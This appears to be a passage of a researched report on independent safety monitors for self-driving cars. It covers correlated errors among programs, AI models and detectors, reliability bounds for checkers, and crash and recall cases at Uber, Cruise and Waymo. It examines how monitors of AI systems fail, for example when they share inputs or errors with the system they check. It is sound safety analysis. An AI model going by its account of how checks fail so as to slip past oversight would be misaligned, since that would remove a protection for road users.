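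### Twenty-seven programs and their shared mistakes

Engineers once hoped that separate development would make failures independent. In N-version programming, several teams each write a program from the same specification, and the computer runs all the versions and takes the majority answer. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested this hope with 27 students at two American universities.

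Each student wrote a program to decide from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor, without discussing it with the others. Every program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million more cases and compared the results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program. The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and 23, including those six, were right more than 99.9 percent of the time.

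But two or more programs failed together in 1,255 cases. If the programs had failed independently, this would have happened in only about 126 cases, judging by the test statistic that Knight and Leveson report. In two cases, eight programs failed at once. The shared faults they had analysed all involved students from both universities, so a common teacher doesn't explain them. For example, four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because computers round numbers.

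Supporters of N-version programming disputed the experiment, and Knight and Leveson defended it in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. They had studied one problem and fairly short programs, and had originally written that the method might still be useful, though less reliable than the theory of independent failures predicted.

A recent repetition supports both parts of that claim. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the same specification to AI coding agents that used 23 models and three programming languages. Forty-eight of the programs passed the 200 tests. In a million cases, two or more of these programs failed on the same case 429 times, compared with the 115 expected if they had failed independently. Many agents made the same mistake of calculating the circle through three points when the specification asked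 for the smallest circle containing them.

Using a different programming language often didn't change which inputs caused failures. Of the 146 pairs of programs in different languages where both programs failed at least once, 81 pairs failed on exactly the same inputs.

Ron and colleagues also tried every group of three programs with majority voting. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group. Voting was very good at removing mistakes that only one program made. The worst single program failed 10,469 times, while the worst group failed only 419 times. Voting did little to remove shared mistakes. At the 95th percentile, single programs failed 429 times and groups failed 419 times.

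The standard explanation, described in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012), is that some inputs are harder than others for everybody. A failure by one program is evidence that the input is hard, so it raises the probability that another program will fail too. The same applies to a car, although a monitor has an advantage over the 27 programs because its task differs from the driving system's and it can use a different method. But both have to deal with the same street, and fog or glare can make that hard for both.

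### Do different AI models make different mistakes?

Using AI models from different developers may add less variety than a company hopes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined hundreds of language models' answers to multiple-choice questions. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with the 33 percent expected if they chose randomly among the wrong answers. On another set, the figures were 42 and 13 percent.

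Models from the same company had more similar errors, but so did accurate models from different companies. This is discouraging for anyone who wants to pair the best available driving system with the best available checker.

Kim and colleagues also used some models to grade others, counting an answer as correct if it matched the grader's own. The graders overrated models less accurate than themselves because they marked shared mistakes as correct. A critic could overrate a driving system in the same way.

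*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found that, on 568 questions, the forecasting errors of models from three companies had an average correlation of 0.77. It gives the usual correlation between human forecasters as 0.1 to 0.3. Some of the 0.77 must come from events that nobody could have foreseen, but human forecasters face such events too.

Even when at least one model in a group gives the right answer, there may be no simple way to tell which answer is right. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models answered correctly on 98.4 percent of questions. Their majority vote was right on only 84.3 percent, below the best single model's 90.5 percent. Instead of using a vote, a car could brake whenever any one of several monitors reports a danger. This would catch more dangers, but the car would also brake for every monitor's false alarms.

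All these studies use text questions and measure agreement on wrong answers, which isn't quite the right measure for a monitor that can only approve or reject. Gorbett and colleagues come closer. They had pairs of models, drawn from 15 models in five families, judge whether the same statements were true, and counted how often both accepted a false one. When they used one kind of probe to read the models' internal activations, pairing models from different families reduced the correlation between errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false statements that both accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent. With another kind of probe, that share rose from 8.4 to 8.9 percent.

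Gorbett and colleagues explain that correlation accounted for only about half of the shared errors. The models made so many mistakes that the rest would have overlapped by chance. A car's failures are rare, so nearly all joint failures come from correlation. If two systems each failed once in 10,000 scenes, reducing their correlation ρ from 0.36 to 0.26 would prevent about 28 percent of joint failures. That is worth having, but joint failures would still be about 2,600 times as common as if the systems failed independently.

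The same study offers a way to find some shared errors without knowing the right answers, which could help with unlabelled driving recordings. Engineers would give both models two opposite statements, such as "the lane is clear" and "the lane is blocked". If both models accept both statements, both must have made a mistake. But if the lane is blocked and both models consistently call it clear, the test misses the error. The method therefore gives only a minimum number of shared errors, which can be far below the true number if the models rarely contradict themselves.

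### What different architectures and sensors can buy

Developing different versions of a program used to be expensive because each version needed its own team. In *Rethinking Diversity in the Context of Autonomous Systems*, Madahar and Ashmore (2019) point out that machine learning can lower this cost, since developers can train several networks for the same task. How much safety this adds depends on what differs between the networks.

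Nagao and Machida (2026), in *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, measured how often object detectors get the same objects wrong, using images from CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. For each image, they calculated the share of objects that every detector in a group got wrong, including objects the detectors falsely reported. YOLO, FCOS and SSD are different designs of detection network.

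| Detectors | Objects that all of them get wrong |
|---|---|
| One YOLO network, one camera | 19.4% |
| The same network, two cameras 30 cm apart | 15.5% |
| Two versions of YOLO, one camera | 14.5% |
| YOLO and FCOS, one camera | 7.8% |
| FCOS and SSD, one camera | 7.1% |
| The same YOLO network, five cameras | 9.7% |
| Five different designs, one camera | 4.4% |

Two independent detectors, each with an error rate of 19.4 percent, would both be wrong on about 3.8 percent of objects, so even the best pair's errors were far from independent. Pairing a detector with a different design still helped much more than pairing it with a newer version of the same design. SSD was the best partner for FCOS, but a company that chose a checker by accuracy alone would have passed over it, because it was the least accurate of the five designs on its own.

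More varied detectors also disagree more often. One YOLO network got 80.6 percent of objects right, but all five designs got the same object right only 62.8 percent of the time. For the rest, the car needs a rule for deciding which detector's output to use, and a cautious rule will cause more needless braking.

A change of design doesn't always help this much. *Ten Architectures, One Error* (2026) tested ten networks that classify each pixel of an image recorded in many wavelengths of light. The misclassified pixels of any two networks overlapped by about 47 percent on average, and by 54 percent among the four best. In one test, all ten networks got the same 1,779 pixels wrong, almost all of them from two classes. An eleventh network of another design would probably have helped little with these pixels.

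Different kinds of sensor are a more basic form of variety. Low sun can blind a camera while a radar continues to measure distances. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) accepts that this variety helps with isolated weather or light problems, but describes faults that affect several sensors together. If the software delays or freezes the data before combining it, good readings arrive too late. If the car has the wrong values for the positions of its sensors, each sensor seems to work but the combined data is misaligned. A monitor with its own lidar gains little protection from either fault if it uses the same clock and calibration as the driving system.

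There is less direct evidence about networks that use different sensors. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (2021) concluded from preliminary experiments that networks may not make independent errors even when they work from different data. But it cautioned that its results don't directly apply to sensors as different as cameras, lidar and radar.

Better perception also cannot prevent an error in planning. *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* (2026) analysed the simulated collisions of two end-to-end models, DiffusionDrive and SparseDrive. In about 96 percent of them, the model had detected the other road user before hitting it. The study counted a road user as detected if the model found it at least half the time at distances between 5 and 35 metres, and raising or lowering this threshold changed the result only slightly.

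A simple monitor could help with failures like these even if it used the driving system's own list of objects, because that list was usually right and the error was in the plan. However, these collisions all happened in simulation, and a larger share of collisions on real streets could begin with a missed object.

### What a shared foundation model costs

Developers often build several systems by adapting one large pretrained model, called a foundation model. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) shows why this can make joint failures more likely, even if the adapted systems make all their other mistakes independently. Let q be the probability that a system built on a particular foundation model fails in a given scene. If two systems use separate foundation models, the probability that both fail is the square of the average q across foundation models. If they share one, the probability is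 the average of q², which is never smaller and usually larger.

Suppose, with invented figures, that one foundation model in ten is poor at recognising people in wheelchairs. Systems built on a poor model miss half of them, and systems built on any other model miss 1 percent, so the average miss rate is 5.9 percent. If the driving system and the monitor come from separate foundation models, both miss the same person 0.35 percent of the time. If they share one, both miss the same person 2.5 percent of the time, about seven times as often.

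A company such as Waymo, whose driving system and checkers share a foundation model, gets either a good model or a poor one, not the average. With the poor one, both systems would miss the same wheelchair user 25 percent of the time. Adapting that model again would not generally fix a weakness that comes from its original training.

Sharing can still be safer if it lets the company build a much better foundation model. If only one shared model in 100 had the weakness, the joint miss rate would be 0.26 percent, slightly lower than with two separate ordinary models. The company would need evidence that its model was that much better, and a checker derived from the same model would be a poor source of that evidence.

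### A bound for checkers that may be perfect

Littlewood and Rushby found a way to multiply two probabilities without assuming that failures are independent. They started from the protection system of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station. The main protection system has about 100,000 lines of code, so nobody could plausibly claim that it is free of faults. The backup uses simple wired circuits, and its designers might reasonably claim that it has no design faults.

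For a car, let p_A be the probability that the driving system makes a dangerous error in a randomly chosen situation. Let p_B be the probability that the monitor is imperfect, meaning that it would fail in at least one situation. p_B is very different from a failure rate, because a monitor counts as imperfect whether it fails in one situation in a billion or in half of them.

1. A perfect monitor catches every dangerous error, so an accident requires both an error and an imperfect monitor.
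2. Assume the worst about an imperfect monitor, which is that it misses every error. This can only overstate the risk.
3. The probability of an accident is then at most the probability that the driving system errs and the monitor is imperfect.
4. Whether the monitor is imperfect is a permanent fact about its design, the same on an empty road as beside a school. If engineers already know p_A, learning this fact tells them nothing more about whether the driving system will err in the present situation.
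5. They can therefore multiply the two probabilities: P(accident) ≤ p_A × p_B.

Multiplying two failure rates gives the wrong result because a hard scene raises both. This calculation avoids the problem because it assumes a perfect monitor, which doesn't fail even in hard scenes.

If the driving system errs in one situation in 10,000 and the monitor has a 1 percent chance of being imperfect, the bound is one accident in a million situations. Littlewood and Rushby consider a probability of imperfection between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000 credible for formally verified software. A simple monitor helps because a short program is easier to verify completely. The assured backups in Bloomfield and Rushby's ladder of architectures rest on this calculation.

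An assessor also has to allow for causes that could defeat both systems, such as a shared sensor or a misunderstood requirement. Littlewood and Rushby add a separate term for these. In their example of a two-channel protection system, the main channel fails once in 1,000 demands and the backup has a 1 percent chance of being imperfect, which gives a product of one in 100,000. They allow another one in 100,000 for common causes, for a total of about two in 100,000. Cutting the backup's chance of imperfection to 0.1 percent would reduce the total only to about 1.1 in 100,000.

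Assessors never know p_A and p_B exactly, and their doubts about the two may be connected. Littlewood and Rushby cite a later result that allows for this, in which the assessor multiplies the two claimed limits and adds the two doubts. If an assessor is 95 percent confident that p_A is below one in 10,000 and 90 percent confident that p_B is too, the assessor can be at least 85 percent confident that the product is below one in 100 million.

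The bound shows almost no safety benefit from a learned checker. A network that has to recognise pedestrians in camera images will certainly fail on some image, so p_B is practically 1 and the bound is just p_A, the risk without any checker. Such a checker can still be useful, as in the example with hard scenes, where an imperfect monitor prevented nine accidents in ten. The bound leaves out this benefit because step 2 assumes that an imperfect monitor never works.

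Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2017), in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand*, relax the requirement. They call a checker quasi-perfect if it fails with a probability of at most ε, a number so small that a failure is unlikely in the system's lifetime. If p_B is now the probability that the checker is not quasi-perfect, the bound becomes:

P(accident) ≤ ε(1 − p_B) + p_A × p_B

With p_A at one in 10,000, p_B at 1 percent and ε at one in a million, the bound is about two in a million. A learned checker could qualify in principle, because occasional failures are now allowed. But if 1 scene in 1,000 is hard, the checker could miss no more than about one hard scene in 1,000 to meet this ε, and the monitor in the earlier example missed one in ten. Zhao and colleagues suggest an ε of about one in 10,000 for a nuclear protection system, which might face only 100 demands in 50 years.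 A fleet of cars would need a much smaller ε because it meets dangerous situations far more often.

A verified monitor can follow its rule perfectly and still miss a danger, for example when the lidar fails to report an object. Littlewood and Rushby say that the match between a monitor's rule and the real danger varies from one situation to the next, so engineers have to measure how reliable it is and cannot assume it is perfect.

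In 1997, a needless intervention by a monitor on an Airbus A300 blanked the pilots' main instruments while they were trying to recover from a stall. The monitor treated roll rates above 40 degrees per second as a sign of faulty data and reset part of the electronics, but the aircraft really was rolling that fast. The monitor had followed its rule correctly, but the rule was wrong for that situation. Littlewood and Rushby therefore treat needless interventions as a separate risk. If these can do serious harm, the monitor needs either much stronger evidence that it won't intervene needlessly or a gentler response.

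### A better driving system in a less safe car

Terrosi and colleagues tested whether improving a driving system could make its monitor less effective. They trained an end-to-end driving network by trial and error in CARLA and saved it at five stages of training. The monitor used no machine learning and had its own sensor, a simulated lidar. It compared two successive lidar measurements to estimate how fast an object was approaching, and braked if the car was about to get too close to the object to stop in time.

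The team defined 150 trips through a simulated town, each with a different starting point. They combined these with four levels of traffic and four random variations, which gave 2,400 scenarios for each stage. Each trip ended when the car crashed or reached its destination.

The researchers first recorded every trip without the monitor, then repeated the same actions with it running. They allowed the monitor to brake only in the last two seconds before the recorded crash, because an earlier false alarm could have slowed the car and kept it from meeting the danger. Coverage was the share of recorded crashes that the monitor prevented.

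The driving system on its own was safest at stage 5 and next safest at stage 2. The table gives the results for both stages.

| Traffic | Crashes per km without monitor, stage 2 → 5 | Coverage, stage 2 → 5 | Crashes per km with monitor, stage 2 → 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 0.50 → 0.29 | 0.76 → 0.57 | 0.120 → 0.125 |
| Twice the pedestrians | 0.48 → 0.32 | 0.73 → 0.54 | 0.130 → 0.147 |
| Twice the vehicles | 0.69 → 0.51 | 0.75 → 0.60 | 0.173 → 0.204 |
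| Twice as many of both | 0.74 → 0.55 | 0.74 → 0.60 | 0.192 → 0.220 |

In all four kinds of traffic, extra training made the driving system safer on its own but made the complete car less safe. The average crash rate with the monitor rose from 0.154 to 0.174 per kilometre. An engineer who had measured coverage at stage 2 and assumed it still applied would have predicted a fall to 0.107, 39 percent too low.

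The figures for default traffic show how this happened. Over 1,000 km, the stage 2 system would have crashed 500 times, and the monitor would have prevented 380 of those crashes. The stage 5 system would have crashed 290 times, and the monitor would have prevented about 165. Training removed 210 potential crashes, but the monitor prevented about 215 fewer. In effect, the driving system had learned to avoid the crashes that the monitor was already preventing, leaving the difficult ones.

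The monitor was useful at every stage, and the monitored car was considerably safer at stage 5 than at stage 1, when it crashed 0.228 times per kilometre in default traffic. Chance could explain the small rise from 0.120 to 0.125. The larger rises in heavier traffic make a real effect more likely, but all the results come from one course of training. Terrosi and colleagues propose repeating the training to find out how often the effect occurs.

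The simulated car was so immature that it crashed every few kilometres, and the researchers don't expect their numbers to apply to any real vehicle. They don't claim that such surprises are common, only that nobody may assume in a safety argument that they are rare or impossible. They counted a light collision with a fence the same as a serious one with a pedestrian, and their method excluded accidents that the monitor might cause. This exclusion could matter, because at stage 5 the monitor raised a false alarm in about 0.6 percent of time steps in default traffic. At ten steps a second, that averages one every 17 seconds.

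Developers who update a driving system often have to test each new version together with its monitor, because a coverage figure from the previous version is out of date as soon as the driving system makes different errors, even if the monitor has not changed. Simulators that make dangerous traffic more common can reduce the work if engineers run the monitor in them and count the errors it misses. Terrosi and colleagues also ask whether training a driving system on its monitor's alerts would make the problem worse. It plausibly could, because the system would learn to avoid the situations that the monitor recognises.

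Littlewood and Rushby's p_B carries over from one version to the next because it describes only the monitor. Engineers would only need to re-estimate p_A and check that the update introduced no new common causes. But the monitor has to be a plausible candidate for perfection, and leaving out machine learning isn't enough to make it one. The lidar monitor in the experiment contained no neural network, and it still missed at least 24 percent of the crashes at every stage.

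## What have machine checkers done on real roads?

Waymo, Nvidia, Zoox and Mobileye have described checkers that run in a car while it drives, but their descriptions don't include how many crashes the checkers have prevented. Failures are much better documented, because accident reports and recall filings reconstruct some of them in detail. Before one fatal crash, the car's developer had switched off one check and built a delay into another. In another crash, the car dragged an injured pedestrian along the road while carrying out its fallback maneuver.

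### Waymo's validation layer

Waymo's validation layer, which checks each path against physical limits and traffic law, is partly learned. In its August 2026 account, Waymo says the layer uses reinforcement learning and reasoning inspired by generative AI. It doesn't say which parts are trained, so outsiders can't tell how much of the layer engineers could verify.

Waymo's December 2025 account makes the layer look less separate. It says that the company's foundation model includes a "World Decoder", which predicts what other road users will do, generates the car's path and produces "signals for trajectory validation". It also says that the model's explicit lists of objects and road features make safety checks possible during driving, and that a separate layer then verifies each path. This suggests that the layer gets at least some of its information from the model whose paths it checks,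 although Waymo doesn't say so directly.

If the layer uses the driving system's list of objects, it could catch a planning error, such as a path too close to a person on the list, but it could not detect that a person is missing from the list. On Bloomfield and Rushby's ladder of architectures, Waymo would be near level 3 if the layer shares the list and near level 5 if it has separate perception. Engineers cannot assure either level.

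Waymo calls the layer "independent", but this could simply mean that separate software makes the final decision. The company's low crash rates don't show whether the layer is more independent than that, because they measure the safety of the whole car.

### Separate perception at Nvidia, Zoox and Mobileye

*Robotaxi and Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, from Nvidia, which sells computers and driving software to carmakers, describes a safety system called Halos that pairs the company's Alpamayo driving model with "independent safety checks". According to Turing Post, citing Nvidia executive Ali Kani, an end-to-end model that learns to drive from data runs in parallel with classical software that provides redundancy and explicit limits. According to an Nvidia text republished by Self Driving Cars 360, the limits come from deterministic rule-based functions, which always give the same output for the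 same input. The classical software includes automatic emergency braking and its own perception software.

The Mercedes-Benz CLA already uses this pairing, according to daily.dev's summary of an Nvidia article, and the European safety programme Euro NCAP named it the best performer of 2025. That award covers the whole car, including how well it protects passengers in a crash, so it doesn't show what the classical software adds.

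In *NVIDIA Halos Safety Evaluation Framework*, Topan, Anand and colleagues explain why such evidence is hard to produce. Developers have to show that a system fails only about once in every 10 million to 100 million hours, and no fleet can drive that long before production. By the rule of three, even the easier target requires 30 million hours without a failure, which would take 1,000 cars more than three years of driving day and night. Nvidia's answer is to combine road tests, simulation and monitoring of cars already on sale.

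Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, makes a more specific claim of independence than Waymo does. Zoox (2026) says its collision checker uses "its own perception and algorithms" to decide whether a planned path is safe. Zoox's job advertisement *Software Engineer* (2026) adds that the checker runs in parallel with the main AI and processes raw sensor data with both geometric algorithms and deep learning, so it is partly learned. It also seems to share the car's sensors with the driving system, so a fault in a sensor or its calibration could cause errors in both. The checker looks only for obstacles that the car is about to hit, so it would not keep the car out of a closed but empty lane.

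Before each release, Zoox estimates how many miles its vehicles would drive per collision, per injury and per death, and compares the results with targets based on human drivers. The estimate covers software, hardware and operations together and doesn't include a separate figure for the collision checker. The Next Web (2026) points out that Zoox doesn't publish its fleet's current result or a definition of "significantly safer" than a human.

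Mobileye has published more of its logic. Mobileye's *True Redundancy* describes two development cars, one that drives with cameras alone and one that drives with radar and lidar alone. The production design combines the two subsystems. In a separate article, Mobileye explains how a car can choose between systems that disagree. For a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to brake, three systems can vote. But they might propose three different shapes for the lane ahead, which leaves no majority. Mobileye therefore gives them different roles:

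- The Primary proposes a path.
- The Guardian judges whether that path is safe.
- The Fallback, a complete driving system, supplies another path if the Guardian objects.

The car is put on a bad path only if at least two of the Primary, Guardian and Fallback fail together. If each failed independently once in 10,000 situations, the system would fail about three times in 100 million. A correlation of 0.001 between the failures of each pair could make that up to 11 times as frequent. Using different sensors should keep the correlation low, but Mobileye's descriptions include no measurement of it.

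### Do end-to-end models need a separate checker?

Tesla, Wayve and Waabi are developing pure end-to-end systems, according to Axios. Mobileye, a competitor, summarises the reasoning as being that a network that learns from enough driving should eventually match or surpass human drivers, without hand-written code to connect its parts. If that is right, a rule-based checker would increasingly overrule driving decisions that were better than its own.

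A separate checker also has drawbacks. The fallback layer in *SafetyNet* made the simulated car noticeably more passive. *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a review of fallback methods, warns that the logic for switching between redundant systems can itself fail, and that researchers working on algorithms tend to neglect this risk.

Waymo's Thirumalai told Axios that the company had tried pure end-to-end systems and found they didn't meet its safety standard at the scale it operates. He said that even the best AI models still hallucinate, and that a car has no equivalent of reloading the page. Mobileye objects that a network trained on human driving learns common mistakes along with good habits. For example, many people roll through stop signs, and a network may copy them unless something forbids it.

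Both companies sell competing designs, and neither supports these arguments with published test results. Nvidia's design shows that a developer can use an end-to-end model and still check its output, but Axios doesn't report whether Tesla, Wayve or Waabi do this. The disagreement is about the mistakes that a network still makes after extensive training. A checker is worth having if it catches enough of them to justify its needless interventions, which depends on the particular network and checker.

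### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo test car running Uber's driving system struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the crash from the car's own data. The driving system detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, while the car was travelling at 44 mph (71 km/h), but it kept changing its mind about what she was:

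| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None, not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and other, alternating | Stationary or along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
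| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

Whenever the system changed its classification of her, it stopped using her earlier positions. It treated an "other" object as stationary, and it generally predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would travel along that lane. It therefore failed to predict that she would cross in front of the car, although it had been detecting her for more than four seconds. It never classified her as a pedestrian, because Uber hadn't designed it to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

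The system recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, but it suppressed emergency braking for one second to allow time for it to verify the hazard or for the operator to take over. Uber had built in this delay because it worried that false alarms would cause violent and unnecessary manoeuvres. The system didn't alert the operator when the delay began. After the delay, it could not avoid the collision within its braking limits, and Uber had not designed it to brake hard merely to soften an impact. With 0.2 seconds left, it sounded an alert and planned a gentle slowdown. The car hit the pedestrian at 39 mph.

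Removing the delay alone would not have prevented the collision. The recorded speeds imply that the car was about 22 metres from the point of impact when the delay began. Uber limited braking to 7 m/s² and limited how quickly it could build up. Within those limits, the car would still have hit her at more than 30 mph even if it had braked immediately. Police estimated that the car could brake at an average of 0.92 g, or about 9 m/s², on that road. At that rate, it would have needed about 21 metres to stop once the brakes took full effect. An immediate emergency stop without Uber's limits might therefore have prevented the collision, or at least made it much less severe.

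The Volvo also had its own emergency braking, which used radar and a camera and switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Uber and Volvo told NTSB this was because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could misread each other's signals, and because the brakes could not prioritise conflicting commands. False alarms were not a documented reason.

Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement. Its emergency braking would have started 1.4 seconds before impact and avoided a collision in 17 of them, giving her more time to walk clear. In the other three, the car would have hit her at less than 10 mph. This is encouraging evidence for a simple, separate monitor, but it doesn't measure coverage. The simulation assumed perfect sensors and a steady walking pace, and the car was travelling slightly faster than 43 mph, which the NTSB gives as the highest speed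 at which the pedestrian function could work.

With the factory system off, Uber relied on the operator as the fallback. While the car was moving on public roads, she had spent 34 percent of the time looking down towards the centre console, where she had put her phone. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight as contributing factors. After the crash, Uber made Volvo's emergency braking available while its own system was driving, so the conflict between the two systems could evidently be solved.

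### The Cruise crash in San Francisco

On 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a robotaxi from Cruise, then General Motors' self-driving subsidiary. The robotaxi hit her too, then stopped. Exponent, an engineering firm that examined the crash, found that the car could have stayed where it was, but its software wrongly classified the frontal impact as a side collision and began a fallback meant to move the car out of traffic (Carrier Management, 2024). The car drove about 20 feet (6 metres) towards the kerb at 7.7 mph with the pedestrian underneath.

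Several errors contributed to that decision. Most of the pedestrian's body was outside the lidar's view. A wide-angle camera still captured her feet and lower legs, but the software detected her legs only briefly and didn't track them, according to CarSifu's *How GM's Cruise robotaxi tech failures led it to drag pedestrian*. The software also didn't recognise that the car was already in the lane next to the kerb, because the car's estimated position was wrong. Exponent found no fault in the sensors.

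Pulling over is often a sensible fallback, because a car that stops in traffic may cause another crash. Engineers call the safe state at the end of a fallback a minimal risk condition, and *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* gives stopping on the shoulder as an example. In this case, the car had to move to reach that state, and any movement was dangerous.

A monitor that checked the pull-over path against the car's own local model would probably have approved it, since the software was no longer tracking a pedestrian. A cruder rule might have worked better. The car had detected the first collision before it hit her, so it could have stayed still until someone confirmed that she was clear. This rule would sometimes leave a car blocking a lane unnecessarily, but it wouldn't depend on detecting a person beneath the car.

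After a related problem in its own vehicles, Zoox described a check of this kind in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025). The company reported that a stopped car could lose track of a person lying beside it and drive off. If a collision had put the person there, a separate system would detect the impact and alert remote staff, but it would not help someone who had fallen beside the car without being hit.

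The public account of the Cruise crash is less independent than NTSB's account of the Uber crash. The law firm Quinn Emanuel investigated Cruise's response, and Smith (2024) points out that the firm's clients included Cruise and General Motors. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's driverless permit three weeks after the crash. According to Luu's summary of the law firm's report, the DMV said that Cruise had failed to disclose the car's second movement. That omission would have concealed the fallback's failure.

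### Waymo's recalls and the freeway ban

Waymo has reported several faults to the US vehicle safety regulator in recall filings. The company's own explanations in these filings show that a car can respond wrongly to a hazard even when it has recognised it.

In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo explains why its cars stopped for school buses and then drove on while the buses' red lights were still flashing or their stop arms were out. The driving system had an older feature meant to keep the car from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. An August 2025 release changed how the system predicted the behaviour of other road users. After that, the system sometimes wrongly determined that the car was in the way, and the car moved off. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations but no collisions.

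A validation layer that enforces traffic law should have rejected that manoeuvre. It may have had no rule about school buses, or it may have relied on the driving system's output that the car was blocking the bus. It may also not have been in service yet, since Waymo's December 2025 account doesn't give a date for the layer's introduction and the recall filing doesn't mention the layer.

The case also shows that a change in one part of the software can expose a weakness in another. Waymo's monitoring of its fleet identified the first known event, on 22 September. Engineers investigated after the rate of such events rose, and they began rolling out a fix on 5 November. Checking away from the road found the problem, but only after the new software had been carrying passengers for weeks.

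Flooding exposed a different weakness. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car on a road with a 40 mph limit detected water that might be too deep to cross. It slowed down but didn't stop, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). The car already had the information it needed, so better detection alone would not have helped. As an interim measure, Waymo kept its cars out of places and weather where they were more likely to meet flooded, faster roads. This narrowed the operational design domain but did not correct the decision to keep driving.

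Freeway construction has been harder to handle. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes six events in Phoenix in April in which Waymo cars drove past signs for closed ramps. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction. Waymo said the cars failed to recognise the construction zone, gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both.

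These two causes need different checks. If the driving system failed to recognise the closure, a layer that shared its perception would probably have missed it too. If the system recognised the closure but prioritised another hazard, even a layer with shared perception could have rejected the path. Waymo doesn't say how many of the 13 cases had each cause, and it doesn't mention the validation layer in this filing or the one about flooding. There is no public explanation of why the layer allowed these manoeuvres.

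Waymo updated the software in June to recognise construction zones better, give them more priority and slow down when uncertain. Waymo also made it easier for remote staff to help a car that had entered one. Freeway service began to resume on 25 June. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* reports that three cars entered an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame on 5 November. The next day, another Waymo car tried to pass police vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280, and an officer swerved in front of it.

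These incidents led California to ban Waymo from freeways on 11 November. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that the DMV cited "recurring incursions" into construction zones despite earlier corrective action. Waymo called them "largely isolated incidents" but also paused freeway rides in its other markets.

Later that month, Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles for entering closed freeway lanes and failing to stay stopped when police signalled by hand (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). In its August account, Waymo had given a police officer's hand signals as an example of a scene that its vision-language model helps the car understand. The recall doesn't show which part of the software failed, but it shows that having such a model on board was not enough to prevent these errors.

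Several cars often made the same mistake on the same day. They run very similar software, so if one car's driving system and validation layer both mishandle a scene, the next car's easily can too. A fleet-wide check could limit these repeats by closing a stretch of road to every car as soon as one enters a construction zone there.

### Where another check might have helped

A different check could plausibly have prevented each of these failures, but it would usually have made the cars stop more often:

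| Failure | Check that might have helped | Likely cost |
|---|---|---|
| Uber, pedestrian crossing | Emergency braking with its own sensors and no delay | Needless hard braking |
| Cruise, pedestrian under the car | Rule to stay still after hitting a person | Cars blocking lanes |
| Waymo, school buses | Rule to stay stopped while the stop arm is out | Long waits if the car misreads the arm |
| Waymo, flooded road | Rule to stop before water that may be too deep | Stops for harmless puddles |
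| Waymo, construction zones | Separate detector for closures, with power to veto a path | Sudden stops on a freeway |

Uber is the only one of these companies known to have weakened a check because of false alarms, but they all face the same pressure. A car that waits too long behind a bus or stops on a freeway is also dangerous, and Waymo's feature for school buses was meant to avoid blocking traffic. A setting that causes fewer problems in ordinary driving may be wrong in an emergency.

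The Uber and Cruise crashes also show why a checker may need separate information. In both, the driving system was wrong about where a person was or what she was doing, and a checker using the same information would have been wrong too. *The Safety Shell* reports the same weakness in simulations, where collisions increased in three designs when a fault affected the local models of both their channels. In the school bus and flooding cases, by contrast, the car had detected the bus or the water, so a simple rule might have been enough even without separate perception.

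These cases cannot show how often checkers succeed, because a crash leads to an investigation, but nobody outside the company hears about it when a monitor brakes in time.

### What data would show a checker's contribution?

A company would need to publish what its monitor prevented, what it missed and what harm it caused. For each release and type of road, that means:

- how many paths the monitor rejected, and what the fallback did next
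- what would probably have happened without each intervention
- the crashes and serious traffic violations that the monitor failed to prevent
- the crashes that its interventions caused
- the sensors, perception software and training data that it shares with the driving system

In a made-up example, suppose a monitor intervenes 2,000 times in 10 million miles. Engineers replay each case in simulation without the monitor, and 40 of the replays end in a crash. The fleet also has ten crashes that the monitor should have prevented but didn't. Its coverage of crashes is 40 out of 50, or 80 percent. Up to 1,960 of the interventions were false alarms, about one every 5,100 miles. If needless braking caused four crashes, the monitor prevented a net 36 crashes.

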